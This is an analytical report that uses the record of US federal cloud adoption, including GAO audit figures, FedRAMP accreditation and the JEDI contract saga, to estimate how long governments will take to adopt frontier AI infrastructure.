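# Using Government Cloud Adoption to Forecast How Slowly Governments Will Adopt Frontier AI Infrastructure

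## Cloud, frontier AI infrastructure and what counts as adoption

Cloud computing means renting computing power, storage and software over a network instead of buying and running machines. In 2010 the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees US federal agencies for the White House, began requiring those agencies to move their computing to the cloud where feasible, and several other governments soon gave similar orders. The move took far longer than its sponsors planned. OMB issued a second strategy in 2019 to speed it up, but *Cloud Computing* (2026), an audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO) for Congress, found that 15 of 24 agencies still reported difficulty obtaining cloud services with security approval.

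Governments are now adopting frontier AI, and their adoption of the cloud is the most obvious precedent for how long that might take. Frontier AI infrastructure means the most capable current AI models and the computing, hosting and data connections that an agency needs to use them. Estimating when agencies adopt it first requires a definition of adoption, because the word could apply both to an agency that has signed a contract and to one that has rebuilt its claims office around a model.

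### What an agency rents

The standard US definition of cloud computing comes from *The NIST Definition of Cloud Computing* (Mell and Grance, 2011), published that September by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards body. The document lists five characteristics. Customers can get server time or storage without involving the provider's staff. They reach the service over a network from ordinary devices such as laptops and phones. The provider pools its machines among many customers, who generally do not know exactly where their data is stored. Capacity grows and shrinks with demand. The provider meters each customer's use and usually charges accordingly. An agency with its own data centre, by contrast, has to buy enough machines for its busiest day, even though it needs fewer on other days.

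Mell and Grance also sorted cloud services into three models, according to how much the customer still manages:

- With infrastructure as a service, the agency rents raw processing, storage and networks. The provider looks after the hardware, and the agency installs and runs the operating system and everything above it.
- With platform as a service, the provider runs the operating system too and supplies programming tools. The agency writes and controls its own applications.
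- With software as a service, the agency rents a finished application, such as web-based email, and manages little beyond its settings and user accounts.

In all three, GAO notes, the agency shares responsibility for security, at the least for its data and for who may log in.

An agency that moves staff email to a rented application replaces one program with another that does the same job. If it moves a decades-old benefits system onto rented infrastructure, it still has to maintain the old code, and often has to rewrite it first. Both count as "moving to the cloud", but an average delay across the two would not describe either kind of move.

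### Four layers of frontier AI infrastructure

The same problem arises with AI. *The AI Adoption Gap* (Vaintrob, 2025) separates individual employees' use of assistants from deeper changes, such as automating an institution's processes or reshaping how it makes decisions. For forecasting, it helps to divide adoption further, into four layers that differ in how much an agency has to change before it can use them.

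Staff assistants are chat tools that employees use to draft, summarise, search or write code. They are software as a service, and an agency can start using them without changing its other systems. Kelley (2026), in *OpenAI's advanced models have gone live for government use*, reported in August that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models had reached agencies through ChatGPT Enterprise. That product already had authorisation from FedRAMP, a US programme begun in 2011 that sets one security review for cloud services so that agencies can reuse it.

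A second layer consists of models that an agency calls from its own software. The agency's developers write a program that sends a document to a model and uses the answer, and employees may never see a chat window. This is close to platform as a service. On 1 September 2026, AWS (2026), Amazon's cloud business, added Claude Fable 5.1, a frontier model from Anthropic, to the government version of Bedrock, the service through which customers' programs call models.

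The next layer is agents connected to government records. An agent is a model that carries out a task in many steps and operates other software as it goes. This layer starts when an agent can read or change an agency's own files, such as tax returns, patient notes or contracts. Most of Vaintrob's examples of deep integration belong here, including a system at the securities regulator that scans for early signs of market manipulation and one at the Commerce Department's export-control bureau that monitors compliance.

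Companies already sell agents to government. According to FedScoop's *Anthropic adds Fable 5.1 to Claude for Government* (2026), Anthropic opened a public test of its desktop agent tools for government customers in July 2026 and expected to release them fully that autumn. But before a desktop tool can work with a department's case files, somebody has to build a connection to each system and somebody else has to approve it. Teresa Carlson, who runs Anthropic's public-sector business, conceded that some organisations were not yet ready for the models' full capabilities. A vendor has little reason to understate its customers' readiness, so her remark deserves some weight.

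The last layer is classified and government-dedicated computing, meaning machines and networks that a government does not share with the public. Mell and Grance call such an arrangement a private cloud if it serves one organisation, and a community cloud if it serves several with common concerns such as security. Carlson said that Anthropic's Mythos and Opus models would become available on the "high side", the industry term for classified networks. Assistants, models called by other software, and agents can all run on classified machines, so a single department can adopt the same product at quite different dates on its classified and unclassified networks.

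### Five stages and the lag between them

Within each layer, adoption has five stages: availability, purchase, accreditation, integration and routine use.

Availability is the date on which a supplier offers the product in a form that government can buy. Purchase is the date on which an agency signs for it, often through a government-wide agreement. Purchases have become poor evidence of use. ProPublica's *The Federal Government Is Rushing Toward AI* (2026) lists the prices that the Trump administration negotiated in 2025: $1 for ChatGPT, 47 cents for Google's Gemini and 42 cents for xAI's Grok. At those prices, an agency can buy a product that nobody there intends to use. OpenAI's *Expanding AI access and cyber defense* describes the September 2026 successor to the ChatGPT deal, which waives the normal licence fee of $15 per user per month and takes half off usage. Will (2026) reports in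 *OpenAI, GSA strike OneGov deal for ChatGPT through 2028* that the new price depends on consumption, as a cloud bill does. That could make spending a better signal than it was, if the records are accurate, but GAO judged the government's contract database too imprecise to add up what agencies spend even on cloud.

Accreditation is the whole process of security review and approval before a government may use a service. For a US agency, it ends in an authority to operate (ATO), an official's signed decision to accept the security risk of running a system. Under NIST's glossary entry *authorization to operate*, a senior official explicitly accepts the risk to the agency, individuals and the nation, which explains some of the caution around signing.

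How strict the review has to be depends on the impact level, which grades the harm a breach would cause. Civilian agencies rate each of their systems low, moderate or high for the harm that would follow if information leaked, if someone tampered with it or if it became unavailable, and the highest of the three ratings sets the level for the whole system (Carbone 2026, *FedRAMP Impact Levels*). FedRAMP's *Important Considerations* lists police, health and financial systems among the usual high-impact cases. The Defense Department has its own scale, set out in the *Cloud Computing Security Requirements Guide* from its information systems agency, DISA. The scale runs from 2, for information cleared for the public, through 4 and 5 to 6, for secrets, and DOD (2025) kept the same four levels. Since June 2026 FedRAMP has graded cloud services in classes A to D, which describe how much evidence the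 provider commits to supply. FedRAMP tells agencies not to treat these classes as equivalent to impact levels.

Integration is the work of connecting the product to the agency's log-ins, data and procedures. Routine use begins when people or programs rely on the product in ordinary work. No single event marks its start, so a forecaster has to choose a threshold, such as half the staff using the product every week.

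A lag is the time between two events, so it is only meaningful if both are specified. AWS released Fable 5.1 to commercial and government customers on the same day, 1 September, so the lag in availability was zero (AWS, 2026). The release date does not show when any agency bought the model, approved it or built something with it.

The Pentagon's adoption of ChatGPT shows how much the measured lag can depend on the starting event. Tucker (2026), in *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*, reported on 31 August 2026 that the department had approved the product for unclassified work after months of security testing. The lag is 45 months if counted from ChatGPT's public debut in November 2022, but under nine months if counted from December 2025, when the department opened the AI platform that now carries ChatGPT. The longer figure includes years when the department may not have been trying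 to approve ChatGPT, and the 2026 product shares little with the 2022 version except the name. The shorter figure omits any time the department spent deciding that it wanted such a platform. Neither figure isolates the length of the security review, which a forecaster would most want to apply to the next product.

Lags can also overlap, so adding them together can overstate the wait. If a purchase takes 12 months and accreditation takes 18, an agency waits 30 months when one follows the other, but only 18 when they start together. A forecast that sums delays from separate studies will therefore tend to overestimate the total delay unless the stages run one after another. The first agency to adopt also usually has a much shorter lag than a typical agency, so a forecast has to state which one it covers.

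AI adds a complication because "frontier" refers to the best models of the day. An agency that moved its email to the cloud in 2014 had still moved it in 2016, but an agency that takes three years to install a model ends up with an old one. Vaintrob adds that if AI progress speeds up, a constant lag in years becomes a widening gap in capability.

### One platform, several answers

The platform in the ChatGPT example is GenAI.mil, which the Defense Department opened in December 2025 to give service members, civilian staff and contractors access to commercial models. At the end of August 2026 the department added ChatGPT and Grok to the platform, which already offered Gemini, making them available to 3 million people (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access*). Three weeks later, *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'* (Harper,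 2026) reported figures for actual use from James Mazol, a deputy undersecretary of defense.

| Measure | People | Share of 3 million |
|---|---|---|
| Have access | 3 million | 100% |
| Have used it | 1.7 million | 57% |
| Use generative AI almost every day | about 500,000 | 17% |

The department's adoption is complete by the first measure but only just above one person in six by the last. Use has still grown a great deal. Mazol estimated that roughly 80,000 people in the department were using generative AI in January 2025, at the start of the second Trump administration.

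The middle row is uncertain. Two days after Mazol's talk, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) reported a larger figure from the Pentagon's top AI officer. The number of users in one week cannot exceed the number who have ever used the platform, so either Mazol's count was out of date or the two officials were counting different groups. Contractors may account for some of the gap, since they can use the platform and the 3 million may not include them. Both men were describing a programme that their own department runs. A forecast that relies on "share of staff who use it" should allow for an error of at least ten percentage points here.

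All these numbers are for unclassified networks. Mazol was still speaking about the secret and top-secret networks in the future tense. Adoption of agents is harder to date. Defense staff had built 100,000 of them on GenAI.mil by April 2026, but that count doesn't show how many can reach a personnel file or a supply database, or how many are still in use. In September the AI chief, Cameron Stanley, said the department was looking at how to change its approach to integrating agents, and that he worried there would not be enough computing capacity. A forecaster could therefore defend December 2025 as the date the Pentagon adopted frontier AI for staff assistants, but would probably have to give a future date for agents connected to records.

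### The question for the cloud record

Vaintrob expects the US government to fall further behind private firms because it has too few technical staff, buys slowly and relies on old systems. Vaintrob also warns that delay now makes a hasty catch-up in a later crisis more likely. In ProPublica's view, agencies are already rushing into AI as they did into the cloud, and the FedRAMP office has too few staff to check what they buy.

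The cloud record can help to judge between them only if the delays agencies met in adopting cloud predict the delays they will meet with AI, which may be true for only some layers. Such a prediction uses a reference class, a set of past cases from which to estimate how long a new case will take. If twenty comparable projects took a median of six years, the forecaster starts with an estimate of six years for the next one and changes it only for a specific reason.

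"Government cloud adoption" is too broad to serve as one reference class. The closest match for AI assistants for staff is probably the switch to rented email and office software. Agents connected to records look more like the migration of old core systems, and the precedent for classified AI is the building of secret-level clouds. Some of the old delays should not recur, because an assistant that runs on a cloud service the agency has already approved starts with part of the work done.

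## Measuring how long US agencies took to move to the cloud

The seven agencies that GAO audited in 2012 had each moved at least one service to the cloud within about a year of the White House's order. Fifteen years after the order, cloud contracts make up roughly 7% of planned federal IT spending, although planners had thought a quarter could move. A forecaster who wants a single figure for the adoption lag therefore has to decide what to count as adoption and know how reliable the counts are.

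### The order and its deadlines

OMB's Cloud First policy dates from 9 December 2010, when Vivek Kundra (2010), the federal chief information officer, published *25 Point Implementation Plan to Reform Federal Information Technology Management*. Agencies planning a new system had to default to a cloud service whenever a secure, reliable and cost-effective one existed. Kundra also told agencies to choose three services each that "must move". Each agency had three months to name them, 12 months to move one and 18 months to move the other two, so the final deadline was June 2012.

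Kundra set deadlines for only those three services. Agencies chose the services themselves, so they could pick ones that were easy to move.

The agencies did well by this narrow test. According to GAO's *Information Technology Reform* (2012), all seven named their services on time and had at least one in the cloud by December 2011. Two expected to miss the June 2012 deadline and finish between August and December. GAO had picked the seven partly for their experience with cloud services, so the average agency may have done worse. OMB described the whole Cloud First item in its plan as complete. In a second 2012 audit, also titled *Information Technology Reform*, GAO rated it only partly complete, and GAO still disputed OMB's description when it closed the matter.

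Two months after the order, Kundra set out a larger ambition in *Federal Cloud Computing Strategy* (2011), estimating that $20 billion of the government's $80 billion in yearly IT spending was a "potential target for migration". The figure came from the agencies' own estimates. It was the cost of systems that could move, though Federal News Network mistook it for savings in *Feds could save $20 billion using cloud computing*. Kundra set no target year for moving them. Kevin Plexico of the consultancy Input told the E-Commerce Times in 2011 that cloud spending would take "a long, long while" to reach $20 billion. Input expected federal cloud spending to grow from $440 million in 2010 to $1.44 billion in 2015.

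OMB replaced Cloud First with Cloud Smart in June 2019. *From Cloud First to Cloud Smart*, by the CIO Council, the forum of agencies' technology chiefs, describes the new strategy as practical guidance on security, procurement and workforce, whereas Cloud First had mainly given agencies broad authority to adopt. Under Cloud Smart, agencies were to choose technology according to their missions. This makes adoption harder to measure after 2019, because an agency may have chosen to keep a system in its own data centre, and GAO's percentages do not distinguish such a system from one that is late to move.

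### The share of budgets and systems

GAO's audits supply percentages from 2012 onwards that are easy to join into one rising line, but they measure different things.

| Fiscal year | Agencies | What the percentage measures | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 7 | IT budget spent on cloud | 1% |
| 2014 | 7 | IT budget set aside for cloud | 2% |
| 2015 to 2017 | 16 | IT spending that went to cloud | 3% each year |
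| 2016 | 16 | IT investments using cloud | 8% |
| 2019 (projected) | 16 | IT investments using cloud | 11% |

GAO reported that the seven agencies' cloud spending rose from $307 million in 2012 to $529 million in 2014, while the number of cloud services they ran rose from 21 to 101. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) went from 3 services to 36, as Health Data Management's *HHS IT Budget Shows Meager Investment in Cloud Computing* noted, but cloud's share of its budget rose only from 0% to 1%. GAO attributed the small rise in budget share partly to agencies not having considered the cloud for about two thirds of their investments.

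An IT investment is a system, or a group of systems, that an agency budgets for as one item. For its April 2019 audit, GAO relied on agencies to report whether each investment used the cloud, and an agency could answer yes if only a portion of it did. A huge benefits system with one small cloud component therefore counts the same as an email service that runs entirely in the cloud. This is probably why cloud made up 9% of investments in fiscal 2017 but only 3% of spending.

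HHS listed $516 million of cloud spending for fiscal 2017, more than any of the other 15 agencies, and projected that 19% of its investments would use cloud services in 2019. Yet it told GAO that it had not completed any migrations.

The government-wide figure depends heavily on the Defense Department, which ran 2,735 of the 6,157 investments and reported that 3% of them used the cloud. The 2019 average for the other agencies, weighted by each one's number of investments, was about 17%. The General Services Administration (GSA), the government's purchasing agency, had the highest share at 38%, followed by the Social Security Administration at 35%. Both had few investments (114 and 66), and Social Security's figure was a projection, up from 13% the year before.

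From fiscal 2017 to fiscal 2018, the reported share fell from 27% to 17% at Homeland Security, from 16% to 7% at Veterans Affairs and from 16% to 8% at the State Department. Agencies are unlikely to have moved that many systems out of the cloud in a year. OMB had reworded the question for fiscal 2018, which GAO thought might explain some of the inconsistency, and Homeland Security admitted that its staff had applied the definition of cloud unevenly. Because the reported shares can swing this much, the rise from 8% to 11% is weak evidence of how fast agencies moved to the cloud.

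### The spending figures and their faults

The 3% in the table comes from the IT Dashboard, OMB's public website for agencies' IT spending. For the same audit, GAO asked the 16 agencies to list their cloud investments of $1 million or more, and those lists add up to $296 million in fiscal 2015 and $1.38 billion in fiscal 2017. Defense had no figure for 2015, but spending at the other 15 agencies still quadrupled. The Dashboard, which covers largely the same agencies, shows cloud spending keeping pace with IT budgets over those two years. Input's forecast of $1.44 billion for 2015 doesn't show which source is right, because it is about five times the total from the agencies' lists but less than the Dashboard's percentage implies.

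The longest run of figures is in the 2026 audit, where GAO reports that yearly spending on cloud contracts went from $2.3 billion to over $10 billion in ten years. That is growth of about 16% a year:

(10 ÷ 2.3)^(1/10) − 1 ≈ 0.16

The $10 billion is about 7% of the roughly $140 billion that the government planned to spend on IT in fiscal 2025. GAO took the $140 billion partly from a Defense budget document that also covers cyberspace activities, so it may include kinds of spending that the $80 billion for 2011 did not. If so, 7% is slightly too low to compare directly with Kundra's figure of one quarter.

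The starting figure is the less reliable of the two. GAO took both figures from the Dashboard and from agencies, and in 2019 OMB staff conceded that the Dashboard reflected only a fraction of what agencies spent on cloud. Officials gave GAO several reasons. Agencies found it hard to isolate cloud costs inside larger contracts, and Justice struggled to track bills that varied with use. Some agencies counted electricity and staff, while others counted only the contract price. Agencies also disagreed about whether to include migration costs, and changes in OMB's guidance left them unsure what to report.

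The Defense Department, by contrast, overreported its cloud spending because it had misread NIST's definition and counted ordinary systems as cloud. When it corrected the mistake, the reported cloud share of its spending fell from 4% to 1%. Because Defense is the largest department, the correction would have hidden growth elsewhere, which may partly explain why the overall share looked flat. GAO still concluded that the totals were probably too low.

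The undercount can affect the growth rate as well as the level. If the early figure of $2.3 billion included only half of real spending and the recent one is complete, spending went from $4.6 billion to $10 billion and grew by about 8% a year, doubling every nine years instead of every five. If both figures miss half, the growth rate stays at 16% and the true level today is nearer 14% of IT spending. GAO's publications don't show which case is correct. OMB began asking for cloud spending by individual investment in fiscal 2019, which should have improved the count, but dropped cloud spending from its guidance for fiscal 2023.

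The government's contract database is not a reliable substitute, even though agencies have to record their contracts there. An official can enter only one product code per contract, for whatever makes up most of the purchase. If an agency buys a new case-management system and hosting is a minor part of the price, the hosting is left out of the cloud total. If hosting is the main item, the whole contract counts as cloud. Officials at 13 of the 24 agencies told GAO that they had contracts with one of these problems. Because these errors can make the totals too high or too low, GAO could not correct for them and left the database's cloud totals out of its audit.

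Comparisons over time also break in October 2020, when officials replaced the single code for cloud with eight. GSA kept the one-code rule when it moved the database to a new website in February 2026. Nine agencies said their own records of cloud spending were better than the database, so a forecaster who needs a figure for one department should ask that department.

### Slow compared with whom?

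The measures above compare agencies with the government's own hopes. Kundra argued for Cloud First by comparing government with business. A web video company had used cloud services to grow from 50 virtual machines to 4,000 in three days as its customers multiplied. The government's 2009 car-scrappage scheme, "Cash for Clunkers", ran in a traditional data centre that officials had equipped for 250,000 transactions. It received about 690,000, broke down within three days of opening and took more than a month to become stable. The contrast explains why the White House wanted the cloud, but it compares a young web company with a rebate scheme that officials set up in a hurry, and it doesn't show how quickly businesses in general moved to the cloud.

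For a March 2025 report, GAO surveyed 18 companies on which of 19 recommended cloud practices they followed, but the survey doesn't date their moves to the cloud. No federal audit compares the government's percentages with a matching series for private firms, so the record cannot show how many years the government was behind business.

That comparison has to use the same measure for agencies and firms. A survey that asks firms whether they buy any cloud service counts a firm once it buys one, and by that standard all seven agencies in the 2012 audit were cloud users by December 2011. Comparing that survey's results with the federal figure of 3% of spending would greatly exaggerate the government's lag. Social Security or the Treasury should also be compared with a large bank or insurer that has decades-old systems, and such a company may have taken just as long.

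Until someone produces a matched series of government and private adoption, forecasters can use the cloud record to estimate how long agencies take to start using a technology after the government orders them to, but not how many years they trail private firms.

### How the start and the finish change the answer

Counting from the December 2010 order, the lag runs from one year to more than fifteen, depending on what counts as having moved.

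| Finish line | When agencies reached it | Years from the order |
|---|---|---|
| One service, 7 agencies | by December 2011 | 1 |
| Three services, 7 agencies | June to December 2012 (partly planned) | 1.5 to 2 |
| A tenth of IT investments, 15 agencies without Defense | fiscal 2016 or earlier | about 5 at most |
| A tenth of IT investments, 16 agencies with Defense | fiscal 2019 (projected) | about 8 |
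| A quarter of IT spending | not yet | more than 15 |

The third row is an estimate. Defense held at least 44% of the investments and reported that 4% of its own used the cloud in 2016. An overall share of 8% then implies about 11% for the other agencies, though rounding could put it anywhere between 10% and 12%. Excluding Defense moves the same milestone three years earlier.

Changing the start date changes the lag by a similar amount. Counting from June 2012, when FedRAMP began operating and agencies could first reuse a shared security review, shortens the lag by 18 months. It also makes the lag negative for the first services, because agencies had already moved them. Counting from when cloud services first went on sale would give a longer lag than any in the table, since companies were using them before Kundra's order. Counting from Cloud Smart gives a lag of seven years so far.

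The measured time depends as much on which agency is chosen as on the start or end date. GSA had already signed a contract to move its email when Kundra published the plan in 2010. The Energy Department did not win funding to move its email until June 2018, when it received $15.2 million from a federal modernisation fund to move 45 systems, and it expected the work to take up to three years. The two agencies started about seven and a half years apart, even though email is among the simplest services an agency can rent.

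The last row of the table needs the most care, because $20 billion of old spending need not turn into $20 billion of cloud bills. It is very unlikely that every migration halves costs, as GSA expected its email move to, but if so, the whole target would amount to $10 billion of cloud contracts, which agencies have already reached. Thirteen of the 16 agencies in the 2019 audit reported $291 million in savings from 2014 to 2017, while all 16 listed about $2.6 billion of cloud spending from 2015 to 2017, which suggests savings nearer a tenth than a half. The savings data cover only 77 of 488 investments. But Treasury officials said they had sometimes paid for an old system and its cloud replacement at the same time, and officials at Homeland Security and Social Security said a number of their cloud investments were new applications that had replaced nothing. Some of today's $10 billion therefore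 paid for no migration.

If the bills are accurate and cloud spending keeps growing by 16% a year from $10 billion in 2025, it will reach $20 billion in about 2030. Kundra's target was also a quarter of the IT budget, which has grown by about 4% a year since 2011. At the same 16% growth, cloud spending would reach that share in about 2037. If early spending was undercounted, the growth rate would be 8%, and cloud spending would reach $20 billion in 2034 and a quarter of the budget some time in the 2050s.

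## Estimating the delay from procurement

An agency can buy a cloud service almost at once if it can order from an existing contract with money already in its budget, but it can wait years if it needs a new contract and new money. Since 2025 the government has tried to let agencies buy AI through existing contracts and budgets. The more this has worked, the less of the cloud's procurement delay a forecast should carry over to AI.

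### From budget request to award

A purchase that needs new money starts with the budget. Agencies begin drafting their budgets about 18 months before the fiscal year opens on 1 October, so an office that made a request in April 2026 could not spend the money until October 2027, or later if Congress passed the budget late. In *Accelerating Federal Cloud Adoption for Modernization and Security*, a report from the think tank CSIS, James Lewis argues that moving to the cloud takes several annual budget rounds. Agencies can't be sure how much Congress will give them or when, and Lewis notes that they find it easier to keep funding an old system than to win funding for its replacement.

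Meanwhile, officials write down what they need, study the market and seek approval inside the agency. In GAO's 2026 audit, 17 of the 24 agencies put cloud purchases before a review board. The contracting office then publishes a solicitation, evaluates the bids and signs a contract with the winner. A company that objects to the terms or result of the competition can protest to GAO or sue in the Court of Federal Claims.

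Agencies can shorten some of these steps. Six keep catalogues of approved cloud services, so staff don't have to do the market research, and the Education Department chose a supplier 15 days faster by using methods from Homeland Security's procurement laboratory. Savings of that size matter little if an agency must wait 18 months for funding. Officials can also draft a solicitation before the money arrives, so the wait for funding partly overlaps with the competition.

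### Rules written for fixed prices

GAO asked senior officials at the 24 agencies what made cloud services hard to buy. Seventeen agencies named cost control, and 15 named outdated parts of the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the rulebook for federal purchases. Seventeen agencies said OMB and NIST had issued conflicting guidance on the lists of software components that vendors supply with their products.

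The complaints about costs and about the FAR both arise because a cloud bill varies with use, while a fixed-price contract sets the quantity and price beforehand. Ten of the 15 agencies said that the FAR offered no contract type suited to such bills. Energy Department officials found it hard to know in advance which services they would need and for how long. The US Agency for International Development had a metered service under a fixed-price contract, and it had to collect price proposals for each level of use it might reach before it could write the next contract. One Air Force cloud contract needed more than 400 line items.

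Officials also disagree about whether the FAR allows agencies to buy cloud through time-and-materials contracts, under which the buyer pays for hours worked and materials used. These contracts come closer to a metered bill. GSA's purchasing arm told the auditors that the FAR does not explicitly forbid them for cloud and that several agencies use them, but technical specialists at GSA read the FAR as forbidding them.

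The text has changed slowly. The FAR's definition of information technology dates from 2004, and the FAR still has no definition of cloud computing, more than 15 years after OMB told agencies to buy it. OMB proposed adding one in October 2023 but had not finalised the rule by May 2026. Officials revised all 53 parts of the FAR between April and October 2025 and left the definition out. In 2021 GSA wrote a procedure for paying for cloud services by usage, but it covers only orders through GSA's schedule of pre-negotiated contracts. On the day GAO published its audit, the government requested comment on further proposals to simplify the FAR, according to FedScoop's *Outdated, conflicting guidance causes cloud procurement problems, watchdog says*.

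GAO counted how many agencies complained but did not measure how long the delays lasted, so a forecaster can't use its audit to estimate the delay in months. Cloud contracts grew past $10 billion a year under the same rules, which suggests that the rules make purchases laborious more often than they prevent them. The rules also cost agencies money. Cloud providers give discounts to customers who commit to a level of use in advance, and GSA estimated that agencies could save $2.35 billion of about $7 billion in infrastructure spending over five years by using these discounts and managing their costs better.

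The rules may cause more delay by making officials hesitate over the bill. Commerce Department officials said that usage after a migration differed from usage on their own machines, that the uncertainty lasted for the first few years, and that the department might not have the money to cover an overrun. The law requires agencies to commit funds in advance, so an official who cannot predict a metered bill has good reason to start small.

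### JEDI and its replacement

The Defense Department took more than five years to sign a contract for one cloud service that all its branches could use. Patrick Shanahan, then deputy defense secretary, launched the effort on 13 September 2017 with a memo in which he called speed and security "of the essence". Officials named the purchase the Joint Enterprise Defense Infrastructure, or JEDI. By March 2018 they planned to sign a contract that September, 12 months after the memo, according to Kuldell and Konkel's timeline for the trade site Nextgov.

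JEDI's design gave losing bidders reason to challenge the procurement. The department wanted a single supplier for unclassified, secret and top-secret work, under a contract worth up to $10 billion over ten years, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Department of Defense's JEDI Cloud Program* (2019). The contract guaranteed the winner only $1 million and two years, and officials said JEDI would be one cloud among many, but opponents feared that a single winner would shut out later competition.

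The department published the final solicitation on 26 July 2018 (Euronews, 2021) and gave companies until October to bid, which was after the planned award date. Oracle protested to GAO and lost, then sued, alleging among other things that three former Defense employees had skewed the competition towards Amazon. The department's investigators found that individuals had broken ethics rules but that their conduct had not affected the procurement, and the court ruled against Oracle on 12 July 2019. Mark Esper, the new defense secretary, then reviewed the programme himself. The department chose Microsoft in October 2019, according to CSIS's *The Pentagon Issues Order 66 to Terminate JEDI*, or in November, according to Euronews.

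Amazon also sued, arguing that it had lost because of President Trump's bias against its founder, Jeff Bezos. A judge froze the work in 2020, according to Tom's Hardware's *US Department of Defense Cancels the Controversial $10B JEDI Cloud Contract*. The department chose Microsoft again, and Amazon challenged that decision too. According to the law firm PilieroMazza, the court refused to dismiss Amazon's case in spring 2021, and the department cancelled JEDI about two months later, on 6 July. JEDI had not delivered any computing by then.

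The department planned to use several suppliers for the replacement, the Joint Warfighter Cloud Capability (JWCC). According to the Air Force Sustainment Center, the department hoped to have contracts by April 2022. Nextgov's *DOD’s Long and Winding Road to (Hopefully) Deploying an Enterprise Cloud* (2022) reported that in late March 2022 the department moved the date to December because reviewing four vendors was taking longer than officials had expected. The department awarded the contracts that December, 63 months after Shanahan's memo and 51 months later than originally planned.

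| Cause | Period | Months lost |
|---|---|---|
| Late solicitation and evaluation of bids, during Oracle's protest and lawsuit | September 2018 to July 2019 | 10 |
| End of the evaluation and Esper's review | July to October 2019 | 3 |
| Amazon's lawsuit | October 2019 to July 2021 | 21 |
| New competition for JWCC | July 2021 to December 2022 | 17 |
| Total | | 51 |

Oracle's lawsuit probably delayed the department by less than ten months. Officials were still finishing their evaluation of bids in August 2019, after the court had ruled, so much of that time would have passed anyway.

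Amazon's lawsuit may have caused more than 21 months of delay. The Department of Defense's *Future of the Joint Enterprise Defense Infrastructure Cloud Contract* attributes the cancellation to changes in the department's needs and in the market. John Sherman, the acting chief information officer, defended the choice of a single supplier as right for 2018 and, according to Federal News Network, said JEDI might still have met the department's needs about a year before the cancellation. If so, the contract became outdated while the lawsuit held it up, and the lawsuit also caused the 17-month delay for a new competition, bringing the total to 38 months. The timing suggests that the department also wanted to end the lawsuit, since the court had just ensured that the case would continue. A freeze of the same length would do even more damage to a contract for a particular AI model.

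Few agencies will ever run a purchase like JEDI. Most protests concern smaller sums, and GAO dismissed one against a $7 million support contract for JEDI in about five weeks. The Pentagon also had cloud services in the meantime, and reported more than 500 separate cloud installations in mid-2018. The 63 months therefore measure the wait for one department-wide contract and are a poor guide to when its staff first used the cloud.

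Both competitions took about twice as long as the department planned. It planned to award JEDI in 12 months and took 25, not counting Amazon's lawsuit. It planned nine months for JWCC and took 17. These are two purchases by one buyer, and people remember them because they ran late, so doubling an official schedule is a cautious adjustment for a large competition and probably too much for a routine order.

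### AI for a dollar

In April 2025 GSA launched OneGov, which replaces hundreds of agency contracts with a single deal between each company and the whole government. By January 2026 it had agreements with 19 software and cloud companies. The AI agreements removed two of the waits described above. Agencies did not need a new budget line to pay introductory prices such as $1 for ChatGPT, and because GSA signed with rival AI companies at the same time, none of them had a reason to sue over losing a $10 billion contract.

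Most of those prices lasted about a year. Three AI deals were due to end on 30 September 2026, and the 42-cent Grok deal was not one of them.

| Product | Introductory price | What happened in autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | $1 per agency | Half-price metered use from October 2026 to the end of 2028 |
| Claude | $1 per user | One-month extension, then 40% off metered use |
| Gemini | 47 cents per agency | Two extensions, the latest to 28 February 2027 |
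| USAi, GSA's own AI platform | Free | GSA now charges agencies |

The new ChatGPT and Claude deals have no minimum purchase. *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts* (Wilkinson, 2026) described agencies as dealing with a dependence on promotional prices. *Google again extends GSA OneGov deal for Gemini* (Will, 2026) reported that Google's deal expired on a Sunday and GSA posted the new end date that Tuesday. Weeks earlier, GSA had stopped offering USAi to agencies for free, according to *USAi is no longer free for federal agencies, website update says* (Will, 2026).

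These renewals bring back the problem that agencies described to GAO. A $1 price fits a fixed-price contract, but under the new deals agencies pay by the token, a fragment of text that the model reads or writes, so the bill depends on how much staff use the product and how long its answers are. The consultancy Gartner, which Wilkinson cites, says vendors disclose too little about how they count and bill tokens for customers to predict costs. Tracy Woo of Forrester, another consultancy, warns that a few heavy users can account for a disproportionate share of the bill. GSA's 2021 procedure for metered cloud purchases may help agencies that order AI through its schedule, but the rest face the same gap in the FAR.

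The budget calendar makes this harder. Fiscal 2027 opened on 1 October 2026, but agencies began drafting their budgets for it around April 2025, when GSA was just launching OneGov. They began the fiscal 2028 budgets around April 2026, when ChatGPT still cost a dollar. Fiscal 2029 is the first year for which they can draft a budget from the start with metered prices in mind. It opens in October 2028, three months before OpenAI's discount ends. Agencies can revise a draft budget or move money between accounts, so few will have to switch the tools off, but many will probably cap use before they expand it. GSA advises agencies to set usage limits.

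The sums could be large. Will reported that GSA credits its AI deals with $1.4 billion in savings for about 3.5 million federal employees, or $400 per employee. If GSA measured those savings against list prices, the figure gives a rough idea of how much the discounts kept off agencies' bills, although agencies would never have bought full-price access for everyone.

### A contract clause for AI

GSA has moved faster on contract terms for AI than the government has on cloud. It released a draft AI data safeguarding clause in June, with comments due on 3 August (Edwards, 2026, *GSA Seeks Comments on Draft AI Data Safeguarding Clause*). The final version took effect on 19 October, four months after the draft. GSA saved time by issuing it as a "class deviation", a departure from its own regulations that contracting officers can use before formal rulemaking (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition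 policy for new contracts*). The formal rulemaking, with another round of public comment, is still to come.

The clause applies when the government buys a large language model, or a product in which one is a material feature, and the model handles government data. It does not cover a contractor's internal use of AI. The clause overrides the vendor's terms of service and requires the vendor to report a material violation within 72 hours, according to the law firm Wiley in *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026). The vendor also has seven days to report any material change that makes the model's output notably more biased, weakens its safety guardrails or degrades its performance, so a company that updates its models frequently will often have to judge whether a change must be reported.

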